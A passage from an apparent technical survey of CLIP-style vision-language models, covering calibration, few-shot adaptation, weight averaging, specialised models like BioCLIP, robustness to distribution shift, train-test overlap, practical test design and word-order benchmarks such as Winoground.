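For CLIP and ALIGN, the threshold offers the better trade-off. For SigLIP and ImageBind (a model that also handles sound and other inputs), decoys catch more pictures outside the list but reduce accuracy by roughly twice as much. Neither method is good enough where a wrong label does harm. When the threshold was strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct in this test, CLIP kept only 3.4% of its right answers. That share would be higher where few pictures fall outside the list. Thresholds on the raw cosine similarity did worse than those on the softmax probability, so a similarity of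 0.22 is not a dependable sign of a good match either.

Listing every noun in the dictionary does not help either. When Miller and colleagues added increasing numbers of related classes from WordNet, the models became less accurate and worse at detecting images whose class was not listed. It probably works better to add a few classes for things that do appear in the user's pictures, such as "a parked car" or "an empty pavement", and to set a threshold using those pictures, including some that belong to no class.

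### Calibration

A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. It groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Zero-shot CLIP does fairly well. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average error of 4.4 points over 11 datasets, and *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports 5.0 points on four variants of ImageNet. But the right class is always on the list in these tests, so they don't cover cases like the park bench.

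The standard fix, temperature scaling, replaces the model's scale with the one that gives the correct labels in a validation set the highest probability. A scale of 50 would reduce the 84% above to 63%. The top-ranked class stays the same, so the method corrects confidence without changing accuracy. It requires labelled images, and each model needs its own value. *Language as a Label* found SigLIP poorly calibrated at a temperature that suited the CLIP-type models.

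Calibration needs the most attention after a model is adapted. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* reports that test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt for each unlabelled picture, raised CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet variants from 57.2% to 59.8%, but also raised its calibration error from 5.0 to 12.1 points. Temperature scaling reduced the error only to 6.7 points. TPS, a more accurate method, reached 63.2% accuracy with a calibration error of 28.5 points, or 14.1 after scaling. Anyone who relies on a confidence threshold should therefore reset it after adapting the model.

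### Learning from a few labelled examples

The simplest way to use labelled pictures is a linear probe, which learns the rows of weights from examples and ignores the class names. Radford and colleagues found that, on average over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched a probe trained on the same features with four examples per class. They attribute this to the class name specifying the concept directly, whereas a single photograph of a scooter also contains a street, a rider and a sky, and doesn't show which of these the label refers to. The number of examples per class that a probe needed to match zero-shot CLIP varied widely between datasets. The median was 5.4, but the number was below one for two datasets, 16 for ImageNet and 184 for the highest.

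Discarding the class names wastes information, and later methods keep them. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) compares several of these methods on Stanford Cars, a dataset whose classes are car models. Zero-shot CLIP scores 55.8% on it. The columns give the number of labelled images per class.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 22.9% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 59.3% | 69.1% |
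| CLIP-Adapter | 56.7% | 57.9% | 61.1% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| LP++ | 57.2% | 60.0% | 63.4% | 67.8% | 72.3% |

On pet breeds, a plain linear probe scored 76.2% even with 16 examples per class, against 85.8% for zero-shot CLIP. LP++ is a linear probe that blends the text embeddings into its weights, which removes the penalty for having only one or two examples. *CLIP-Adapter* (2021) freezes both encoders and trains a small extra network on their output, which is far lighter than Florence's adapters.

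Zhou and colleagues' Context Optimization (CoOp) learns the template instead. It replaces "A photo of a" with 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, followed by the class name, and adjusts those 8,192 numbers to classify labelled pictures correctly while both encoders stay frozen. Two examples per class were enough on average to beat hand-written prompts clearly, and with 16 the gain averaged about 15 points. It exceeded 45 points on satellite images, where CLIP's initial accuracy is low.

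The learned vectors don't correspond to readable words, and they overfit the training classes. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) showed that they generalize poorly to other classes in the same dataset, and proposed generating part of the prompt for each image. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that CoOp averages 68.3% accuracy on such classes, compared with 74.3% for zero-shot CLIP, and has nearly three times the calibration error. Ordinary templates are probably better for a user who expects to keep adding classes by typing their names.

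Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in both encoders, was long thought to work poorly with few examples. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) attribute this to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The popular Adam optimiser divides each gradient by an estimate of its usual size. With only a few images, that estimate is too small, so the steps are too large. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not divide gradients this way. With SGD, full fine-tuning beat CoOp, LP++ and other lightweight methods across 11 datasets, at every number of examples from one to 16.

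Step size seems to matter more than the choice of optimiser. When Mrabah and colleagues shrank Adam's first step to match SGD's, average accuracy with Adam on six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above the 74.9% with SGD. Lowering the learning rate also restored Adam's accuracy. Earlier comparisons that ranked full fine-tuning last may therefore reflect a badly set learning rate. The lighter methods still have a practical advantage, because a CoOp prompt takes up a few kilobytes, while full fine-tuning produces a new copy of the whole model for every task.

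### Classes that CLIP does not already know

Cars, pets and flowers are common on the web, so few-shot benchmarks mostly test classes that CLIP saw in training. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tested 13 few-shot methods on classes that they had made CLIP forget. They did this for one dataset at a time, shrinking the weights that mattered much more for that dataset's classes than for others, and checked that accuracy on unrelated datasets barely fell. The few-shot methods' accuracy dropped by about 55 points on average. CoOp fell from 71.4% to 15.3%, and even with 16 examples per class it reached only 22.0%.

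A model made to forget a class may still retain some information about it, so Kravets and colleagues also trained small CLIP models on ImageNet without its dogs, birds or vehicles. Existing methods did about as badly on these missing classes as on forgotten ones, which supports the main result, though these models were weak to begin with. The team's own method, SEPRES, scored 34.7% on birds that a model had forgotten but 17.5% on birds that a model had never seen, so its apparent success (56.4% on average in the main experiment) may partly come from recovering information that remained after forgetting.

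These results suggest that few-shot methods mainly refine knowledge that is already in the encoders. A useful first check is zero-shot accuracy on a small labelled sample. If it is close to chance with sensible class names, a clever prompt method and ten pictures per class will probably not produce a good classifier.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

With plenty of labelled data, full fine-tuning raises accuracy on pictures like the training set, but it can lower accuracy on pictures of other kinds. Wortsman and colleagues found a cheap way round this, called WiSE-FT. They start from the zero-shot classifier, with the text encoder's rows as its last layer, fine-tune it as usual, and then average each weight with its original value:

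θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones and α for a number between 0 and 1. The table shows CLIP's accuracy after training on ImageNet. The last column averages five test sets of the same kinds of object in other forms, including sketches, paintings and unusually hard photographs.

| Model | ImageNet | Other kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
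| Linear classifier, trained on labels | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the weights of the original zero-shot model and those of the fine-tuned model, which began as the original and has not moved far from it. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch normally gives a network no better than a random one. The two models also make different mistakes. In experiments with linear classifiers, where averaging weights amounts to averaging outputs, the fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the zero-shot model was more confident on the unusual sets, so the average tended to follow whichever model was better on those pictures.

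The method adds no computation to training or inference, and trying another α needs no retraining. It also guards against a poor choice of learning rate that ordinary validation would miss. Two learning rates gave accuracies that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on the other test sets. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing else is known, and it is a sensible default for anyone fine-tuning a dual encoder on a substantial dataset. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

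### When a specialised model pays

Biology has hundreds of thousands of classes, many of which look nearly identical to a layperson and have Latin names that web captions seldom use. It also has large labelled collections. *BioCLIP* (Stevens, Wu and colleagues, 2023) continued a CLIP model's contrastive training on 10.4 million images from 454,000 groups of organisms, using eight graphics processors. The training text included common names, scientific names and full classifications, such as "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae Pica hudsonia" for the black-billed magpie. Related species share most of this string, so the model can use what it learned about them to help classify a species it wasn't trained on.

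Average zero-shot accuracy on ten tasks rose from 21.9% to 39.4%. On 400 rare species that Stevens and colleagues had kept out of the new training data, it rose less, from 31.8% to 38.0%. Training on a mixture of name types also helped. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only on common names recognised 24.9% of rare species by common name but 9.5% by scientific name, while one trained on the mixture recognised 26.1% and 24.9% respectively.

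BioCLIP's lead over general models did not last. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) used a slightly different set of ten tasks, on which Google's general-purpose SigLIP averaged 39.5% and the original BioCLIP 37.6%. BioCLIP 2, a larger model trained on 214 million images, regained the lead with 55.6%. Its advantage over SigLIP was very uneven. It scored 83.8% on fungi against SigLIP's 36.9%, but SigLIP scored higher on diseased and healthy crop leaves, with 28.5% against 25.1%.

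Small and medium-sized generative models have also done worse than BioCLIP 2 at identifying organisms. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models with up to 38 billion parameters. The best scored 0.73 out of 1 at naming an organism's class, such as birds or insects, while BioCLIP 2 scored 0.87. For the exact scientific name, the scores were 0.27 and 0.54. The pictures came from BioCLIP 2's own training collection, which gives it an advantage, and the comparison leaves out the leading commercial models.

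Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, tested models small enough to run inside a wildlife camera. On clear photographs of 96 species, the original BioCLIP was right 89.7% of the time and the best generative model, with 8 billion parameters, 56.5%. These photographs came from the website iNaturalist, which also supplied some of BioCLIP's training data. On pictures from real camera traps, BioCLIP's accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 32.0% for its best rival. Some of BioCLIP's lead comes from the scoring, because a generative model can decline to answer, which counted as an error. BioCLIP always names one of the 96 species, even when the camera has photographed something else. BioCLIP took about half a second per picture on an ordinary processor, while the 8-billion-parameter model typically took 18 seconds on a laptop.

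## Measuring accuracy on new tasks and new kinds of images

A model that does well on ImageNet may still fail on traffic signs, or on a pencil drawing of an object it recognises in photographs. Researchers test for these weaknesses separately. Transfer suites test a model on new tasks, each with its own classes. Robustness tests keep ImageNet's classes but use images that differ in kind from the training images, a difference called distribution shift.

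### CLIP's scores on 27 datasets

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a supervised baseline on 27 datasets. The baseline was a linear probe trained on each dataset's labelled images, using features from a ResNet-50. CLIP used no labelled examples from the datasets but scored higher on 16 of them. The table gives the best CLIP model's scores on ten of the datasets, alongside the scores expected from random guessing.

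| Task | Classes | Guessing | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (STL-10) | 10 | 10% | 99.4% |
| Dishes (Food101) | 101 | 1% | 93.8% |
| Cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pets) | 37 | 3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 10% | 88.3% |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 196 | 0.5% | 78.8% |
| Tumours in lymph node tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 2 | 50% | 63.0% |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 10% | 59.6% |
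| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 2% | 52.3% |
| Aircraft variants (FGVC Aircraft) | 100 | 1% | 37.2% |
| Number of objects in a drawn scene (CLEVR) | 8 | 12.5% | 24.8% |

The strong results are on subjects that people photograph and name on the web, and the weak ones are on specialised images or questions that captions rarely answer. The guessing column matters when comparing rows. CLIP's 63% on tumours is close to useless because there are only two classes, while its 52% on traffic signs, with 43 classes, shows it has learned a good deal about signs.

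According to OpenAI's web page announcing CLIP, the model is only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. On the distance task, the largest CLIP model scored 21.9% and the smallest ResNet version scored 42.2%, even though error generally fell with more computation.

On handwritten digits, CLIP scored lower than logistic regression on raw pixels, a very simple classifier, and well below the 99.75% accuracy that OpenAI gives for people. OpenAI's explanation is that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data did not cover. CLIP can read other kinds of text. When Radford and colleagues turned film-review sentences into images, a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings classified them as positive or negative with 80.5% accuracy, about as well as a simple model given the text itself. Web images often contain typed words but probably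 few single handwritten digits.

The team also gave the pet breeds to five people, who had to name the breed in each of 3,669 pictures without searching the internet. They averaged 54%, against 93.5% for CLIP. After seeing one example of each breed they reached 76%, and a second example added almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came on pictures where they had been unsure. These people were not experts, who would do far better, but their improvement shows how much a person can learn from one picture. By contrast, a linear probe on CLIP's features needs about four examples per class to match CLIP's zero-shot score.

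None of CLIP's scores is purely zero-shot. Radford and colleagues admit that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled images, while they developed the model. Someone with a new task and no labels cannot do this and should expect a somewhat lower score. Radford and colleagues also describe their selection of datasets as somewhat haphazard and adapted to what CLIP can do. The average over the suite also needs careful interpretation because it mixes accuracy with other measures, such as a ranking score for hateful memes on which guessing gives 50.

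These figures are from 2021, and newer encoders score higher, but developers still use similar benchmark suites, such as those of DataComp and Mistral.

### Test images in the training data

CLIP's training images came from the web, and so did many of the test sets. If the same picture is in both, a correct answer may reflect memorization. Removing all such pictures before training would require knowing every test in advance, so Radford and colleagues measured the overlap afterwards.

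To find test images that were also in the training data, CLIP's developers first looked for pairs with very similar CLIP embeddings. This produced false matches and missed real ones. Different footballs, or different flowers of one species, had almost identical embeddings, while two copies of a striped or furry picture could have dissimilar embeddings if different programs had resized them. The developers therefore trained a separate network to match pictures with cropped, rescaled, compressed or recoloured copies. They chose a similarity threshold for each dataset by inspecting the matches, and split the test images into an overlapping part and a clean part.

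If a share *s* of the test images overlaps, the inflation of the overall score is

accuracy on all images − accuracy on clean images = *s* × (accuracy on overlapping images − accuracy on clean images)

Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%, and nine datasets had no overlap. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and the largest gain was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird species. Such small shifts are unsurprising, because with an overlap of 2.2%, a model that got 76% of clean images right and every overlapping image right would gain only half a point.

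The overlapping pictures in this check may be easier or harder than the rest, so the difference in accuracy could reflect difficulty as well as memorization. The detector is also designed to find copies, so it misses a training image that shows the same kind of scooter from the same angle. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the check because the training data is private, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out.

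Researchers can check LAION for near-duplicates of test images because its data is public. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a test set of sketches, but of only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images. ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of those validation images, so the supervised models compared with CLIP also have an overlap problem.

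### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on its variants too, so a high score on sketches could simply mean that a model is good overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) set out to separate the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, for which they tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. They defined effective robustness as accuracy under distribution shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

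ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

For a model *f*, acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy as *f*. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained on ImageNet without special robustness techniques, applied the transformation log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) to both accuracies, and fitted a straight line. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and looser for some other shifted test sets.

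A model's ρ can rise simply because its accuracy on the standard test falls. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in acc₂ when a technique is applied to a model. For example, on a test of small changes between video frames, models trained to resist deliberate tampering with pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but training ResNet-50 models this way lowered their accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points.

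Before CLIP, few methods improved robustness to natural shifts. Techniques that protect against artificial noise or blur mostly did not help on new photographs. Among the more accurate models, the best effective robustness on new datasets was about 2 points, achieved by training on much more data. However, one network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness, so more data alone was not sufficient.

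Radford and colleagues then compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | Content | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
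| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

A ResNet-101 is an ordinary model, so its score can stand in for β(76.2%). On ImageNetV2, CLIP's effective robustness is then 70.1 − 64.3 = 5.8 points. The calculation is rougher for the last three rows, because those sets cover only 113 or 200 of ImageNet's classes. Ideally, acc₁ would be measured on the same classes, where the two models may not be equally accurate. Having fewer classes to choose from also helps explain how CLIP can score higher on art than on ImageNet itself. The last row exaggerates the difference most, because ImageNet-A includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a similar model.

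OpenAI claims that CLIP shrinks the robustness gap, the drop from ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, by up to 75%. The 75% figure is an average over seven test sets, two of them made from video, and the reduction varies a lot between them. On ImageNetV2, accuracy drops by 11.9 points for the ResNet-101 and 6.1 for CLIP, so the gap shrinks by about half. On sketches, the drops are 51.0 and 16.0 points, a reduction of 69%.

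Some of CLIP's advantage comes from letting users specify the classes by name. The two video sets use broader categories than ImageNet, so a fixed-label classifier has to pool its scores for several narrow ones. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP each dataset's own class names instead, accuracy rose by 26.9 points on one set and 8.3 on the other. This gain is useful in practice, but it doesn't reflect how well the encoder handles unfamiliar images.

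### What happens after supervised adaptation

Most of the effective robustness disappears once CLIP is adapted to ImageNet with labels. Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Average accuracy over the seven shifted sets fell slightly.

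The adapted model is nearly as accurate on unusual pictures as before. Its ρ falls mainly because acc₁ has risen, and an ordinary model with 85% on ImageNet would be expected to do much better on the shifted sets too. On sketches, accuracy drops by about three points, a loss that WiSE-FT can avoid by averaging weights.

Even a little adaptation reduces CLIP's robustness. A linear probe trained on its features with 16 labelled pictures per class only matched the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, and it was less robust.

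OpenAI presents these results as support for a conjecture that ordinary models "cheat", like a student who has studied only past exam papers. A model trained on ImageNet can exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, which a zero-shot model has had no chance to learn. In the research paper, Radford and colleagues are more cautious. They write that they have no confident explanation, and that the size and variety of the training data or the use of language could equally be responsible.

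Part of CLIP's ρ may also reflect the choice of ImageNet as the reference point. The models that define β were trained on ImageNet and zero-shot CLIP was not, so a score of 76.2% on ImageNet does not reflect the same ability in both. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites later work in which a model's accuracy on its own pretraining data also linearly predicts its accuracy under shift, as one would expect if the right reference point for each model were the data it was trained on.

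### Separating data, language and loss

CLIP differs from a supervised network in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of data, language during training, language in the prompts, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the amount of data based on earlier work, in which training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

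To isolate the effect of language, the researchers needed images with both labels and natural captions. Many ImageNet pictures come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The class name appears somewhere in this text for 94% of the pictures. They then trained a CLIP model on the pictures and captions, and a classifier with the same image encoder on the same pictures and their labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained model 48.7%, but both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on standard images and accuracy on shifted ones. Neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder made the caption-trained model more accurate but not more robust.

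The second experiment used training photographs that produce a robust CLIP model, but left out the text encoder. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from YFCC reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues used an encoder trained on the same photographs with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of an image and uses no text. They fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

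Prompts and the loss did not explain the effect either. In over a hundred trials with different templates, synonyms and random words, prompts changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet's images alone had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution, meaning the kind and variety of images, accounts for almost all of the effect.

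I find no reason in these results to dismiss language altogether, and Fang and colleagues do not do so.

The captions supplied the labels in the second experiment, and text found on the web makes a large and varied collection practical to build. On this account, language matters for assembling the data but adds little once the images are fixed.

Two papers question how far the result extends. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the experiments used models of low accuracy, and still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Models that get a third of ImageNet right may not behave like one that gets three-quarters right. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that the role of language depends more on conditions. In its experiments with about 450,000 images, web pictures could improve robustness when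 the model's text encoder was already trained. Greater variety among the images of each class also improved robustness, which fits Fang and colleagues' explanation.

*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) measured how robust CLIP is when trained on individual datasets and on combinations of them. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' summary, a model trained on a mixture has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. Adding a poor source to a good one can therefore make a model less robust.

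### Removing training images that resemble the tests

If the data is responsible, the reason could simply be that CLIP has already seen similar images. The web contains many sketches, so a test set of sketches may be a distribution shift for an ImageNet model but not for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing images similar to the test set from the training data and training again.

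The researchers measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Accuracy was clearly higher on test images that were more similar to the training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised 35% of the test sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data. For further training runs, the researchers removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M, leaving 199 million pairs. Then removing the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to a test set reduced accuracy on that test set much faster than removing the same number at random.

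Such large cuts remove a lot of useful data along with the lookalikes, so the main experiment was more precise. For each test image, the team found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar. For example, if a zebra sketch's best match in ImageNet had a similarity of 0.6, the team would remove every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. The new CLIP model's training data then had no closer matches to the test sketches than ImageNet did.

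Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall, so close lookalikes cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that some other property of the data must lead the model to learn good representations.

Two features of the design limit that conclusion. First, the experiment measures similarity with CLIP embeddings, a kind of measure that Radford and colleagues had abandoned for finding duplicates, although finding exact copies requires more precision than ranking images by general similarity. Second, it removes only images close to a particular test image. Sketches of things outside ImageNet's classes can remain, and a model might learn from them how drawings relate to objects. The experiment rules out close matches as the main cause, but it does not show that CLIP could handle sketches without having seen any.

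### How often a concept occurs in training

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked which concepts a model recognises, rather than which kinds of image. They collected 4,029 concepts, including class names and nouns in captions, from 27 test sets and counted the image-text pairs containing each one in five training datasets of up to 400 million pairs. A pair counted only if the concept's words appeared in the text and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

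Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀(*n*)

where *n* is the number of matching pairs, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and task. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points. If *b* were 10, going from 1,000 pictures of electric scooters to 10,000 would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 90,000 pictures. This is the "exponential data" of the title. Most concepts are rare in all five datasets, and largely the same ones are rare in each, so collecting another crawl of the same web is an inefficient remedy.

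The correlation may partly reflect difficulty, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. For example, a rare aircraft variant looks like a dozen others, which makes it harder to identify than a dog. Udandarao and colleagues tested a different explanation, that common concepts have more lookalikes in the training data. Using the method of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, they removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million, and the trend remained. It also appeared in a fully synthetic training set.

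Experiments that change the training data directly make a causal explanation more plausible. Radford and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the Flickr photographs from YFCC, and again on an equally large sample of CLIP's own corpus. The average zero-shot scores were almost the same, at 29.6% and 30.0%, but scores on individual subjects differed greatly.

| Task | Trained on Flickr photographs | Trained on a sample of CLIP's corpus |
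|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| Bird species | 19.9% | 4.5% |
| Actions in video frames | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Car models | 3.8% | 10.9% |

Radford and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how much relevant material each set contains, since birds and flowers are popular with photographers. MetaCLIP's balancing likewise improved accuracy on birds but lowered it on cars.

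How damaging this is depends on what "zero-shot" means. Udandarao and colleagues use it for concepts that a model has never seen, and by that definition most of CLIP's results are not zero-shot. Radford and colleagues claimed only that CLIP works on datasets it was not trained on. That claim still holds, but it does not guarantee that CLIP will be accurate on classes that rarely appear on the web.

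Work from 2025 supports the emphasis on coverage. Chuang and colleagues improved landmark recognition by using worldwide data, and Kravets and colleagues reported that few-shot methods fail on missing classes. *MV-RAG* (2025), a paper on generating views of an object from several angles, reports that CLIP gives almost the same similarity score to a rare object's specific name and to its broad category. For an unusual breed of dog, the model may in effect respond only to "dog".

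These findings on data are compatible because they address different questions. Fang and colleagues explain why CLIP as a whole does better on unusual images than models trained on ImageNet, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that training images closely resembling the test images are not the main reason. Udandarao and colleagues explain much of the variation in a single model's accuracy across concepts. Researchers have not yet settled which property of varied data improves accuracy on unusual images, or whether it has the same effect in the larger encoders now in use.

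### Testing a new use

A city that wants to sort street photographs by vehicle can learn little from these averages. It needs to test models on pictures from the cameras it will use, taken on different streets and in varied conditions, including at night and in rain. Pictures from a web search are a poor substitute because they resemble the training data. BioCLIP was much less accurate on camera-trap pictures than on clear photographs, and testing on clear photographs alone would not have revealed the difference.

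The developer should split the labelled pictures into two parts, using one to choose class names, templates and a confidence threshold, and the other only for the final score. Otherwise the result has the same flaw as CLIP's validation-tuned figures. Photographs from the same camera on the same day should go in the same part, since near-identical frames in both would inflate the score. The developer should also check the labels, including some on which the model and the annotator agree. Rechecking only the disagreements tends to raise the model's score, because it misses wrong labels that the model matched.

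The size of the test set limits what it can show. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points with 500 pictures and 18 points with 20. A test with 500 pictures, only 20 of them of electric scooters, therefore gives a usable estimate of overall accuracy but almost no information about accuracy on scooters. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 6,100 pictures. Rare classes that matter need extra pictures, and the overall score then has to be reweighted to match how often each class occurs.

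Each score should also be compared with a baseline. If 85% of the vehicles are cars, a program that always answers "car" is right 85% of the time. A linear probe on the same encoder shows whether labelling more pictures would be worthwhile, and testing a second encoder on the same pictures shows whether the choice of model matters. The report should give results for each class and list the most frequent confusions, because mistaking a moped for a scooter may be harmless, while missing an ambulance is not. The test should include pictures that fit none of the classes, in the proportion expected in actual use.

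The easiest way to avoid overlap with the training data is to test on photographs taken after that data was collected. This let Radford and colleagues rule out overlap for ObjectNet and the hateful memes without relying on the detector. For rare classes, it also helps to offer the model both the specific name and the broad category. If the scores barely differ, as in the *MV-RAG* result, the specific name probably adds nothing.

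A developer has to repeat the test when the cameras, the location or the model changes. They can watch for such changes without new labels by measuring the distance between the embeddings of recent pictures and those of the test set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses four such distances to group datasets as near, middle or far from a set of known classes. For the distances based on images alone, the order was largely the same across three CLIP encoders, but the distance based on class names was too unstable to use by itself. A large distance is a reason to label a fresh sample, while a small one is weaker evidence that the old result still holds, because an encoder that does not distinguish two kinds of picture will also place them close together.

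## Testing for word order, counting, negation and small details

A dual encoder can sort street photographs by vehicle just by recognising objects, but to find "a scooter lying behind a parked car" it must also represent how the objects are related. If its text encoder registered only which words occur, it would return pictures of a car behind a scooter just as readily. Ordinary classification and retrieval scores barely reflect such errors, so researchers have built separate tests for them.

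### Why training rarely requires word order

CLIP is trained to match each image to its text among the 32,768 texts in a batch. For a picture of a horse eating grass, hardly any other text in the batch will mention both a horse and grass, so those two words are enough to find the right one. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse". Exact numbers rarely matter either, because few batches contain two captions that differ only in the number of people.

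Ignoring word order barely raises the training loss when reordered captions are rare. Suppose the text encoder gives a caption and its reordered version the same embedding. If both are in the batch, the duplicate adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the loss for that image. If this happens to one image in 10,000, the average loss rises by at most 0.00007.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much retrieval depends on word order and image layout. They shuffled the words in MS-COCO and Flickr30K captions and, in separate runs, shuffled strips or nine patches cut from the images. Most of the four models, which included CLIP and FLAVA, lost only a little accuracy. Contrastive training is itself a retrieval task, so they argue that it gives a model little reason to learn word order. This is consistent with OpenAI's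 early experiments, in which contrastive training was efficient even when the text encoder received only a bag of words.

### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested word order directly. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, and found a photograph for each caption. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Another pair involves counting. One photograph shows three people and two windows, and the other shows two people and three windows.

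The model scores all four combinations of image and caption. The text score is the share of examples in which it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score is the share in which it picks the right image for both captions. Guessing gives 25% on each. The group score is the share in which it does both, so the two correct combinations must score higher than the two incorrect ones. With random scores, each of the six possible pairs of combinations is equally likely to come out on top, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

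| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP, small version | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
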